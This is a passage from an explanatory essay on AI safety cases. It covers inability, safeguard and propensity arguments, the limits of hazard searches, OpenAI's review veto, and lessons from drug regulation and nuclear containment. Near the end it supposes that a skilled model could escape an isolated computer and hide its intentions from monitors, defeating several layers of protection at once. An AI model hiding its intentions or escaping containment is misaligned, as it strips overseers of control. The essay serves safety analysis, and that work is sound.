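*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In ordinary testing, a company can go ahead if it finds no sign of danger, but a safety case requires it to argue that the risk is acceptable, so a danger nobody examined becomes a gap in the argument.

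The idea isn't new to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three arguments that such a case usually relies on, and they deal with unknown dangers quite differently:

- *The model can't do it.* This argument is only as complete as the list of tests behind it.
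- *The safeguards would stop it.* This can cover an unlisted danger, since a computer with no network connection blocks many attacks that nobody has thought of.
- *The model wouldn't try.* This can cover abilities nobody knows about, as long as the danger comes from the model itself. It does little against a person who misuses the model.

A good safety case would therefore rely less on the first argument and more on the other two. It would also have to argue that the developer had searched widely enough, for example by explaining who searched, for how long, and whether they were still finding new things when they stopped. In the GPT-4o experiment, a fifth of the proposals were still new, so the search was incomplete.

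The reviewers may miss the same dangers as the developer. Under OpenAI's guidelines from September, several senior reviewers, such as the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. The leaders in charge of the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. One worried person could then stop a training run more easily, but the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and they can't veto a run over a danger they haven't thought of. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star".

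### How drug regulators and nuclear engineers handle the unknown

Drug regulators assume that trials will miss something. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. So companies start with small groups, and doctors keep reporting suspected side effects after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after about five years on sale in the United States, because a long trial had shown a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

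This system works fairly well for drugs because the harm is mostly limited to the people who take them. It came too late for many Vioxx patients, but once sales stopped, few new people were at risk. But a person who uses an AI model to make a contagious virus could harm millions who never used the model.

Nuclear engineers put more effort into containing accidents whose cause they didn't predict. They build several barriers between the fuel and the outside world, and the last one, a heavy containment building, is meant to work regardless of what went wrong inside. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a stuck valve and a series of mistakes led to a partial meltdown, but the building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

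Adding barriers reduces risk much less if they can fail together. If three barriers fail independently, each 10 percent of the time, all three fail once in 1,000 times. If a single event also disables all three 2 percent of the time, the total risk rises to about 2.1 percent, nearly all of it from that event. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

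With AI, the model's own skill could make several layers of protection fail at once. A model that is better at hacking is more likely to get out of an isolated computer, and if it's also better at hiding its intentions, the monitors are less likely to notice. OpenAI's Astra was better at both than the company's earlier models. Layers of protection are still worth having, but a company can't assume they fail independently.

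Both industries also learned a lot from their accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that AI companies may not get the same chance, because some harms could be global or irreversible. Although OpenAI can stop a research model in 35 seconds, it can't take back a recipe that someone has already copied down.
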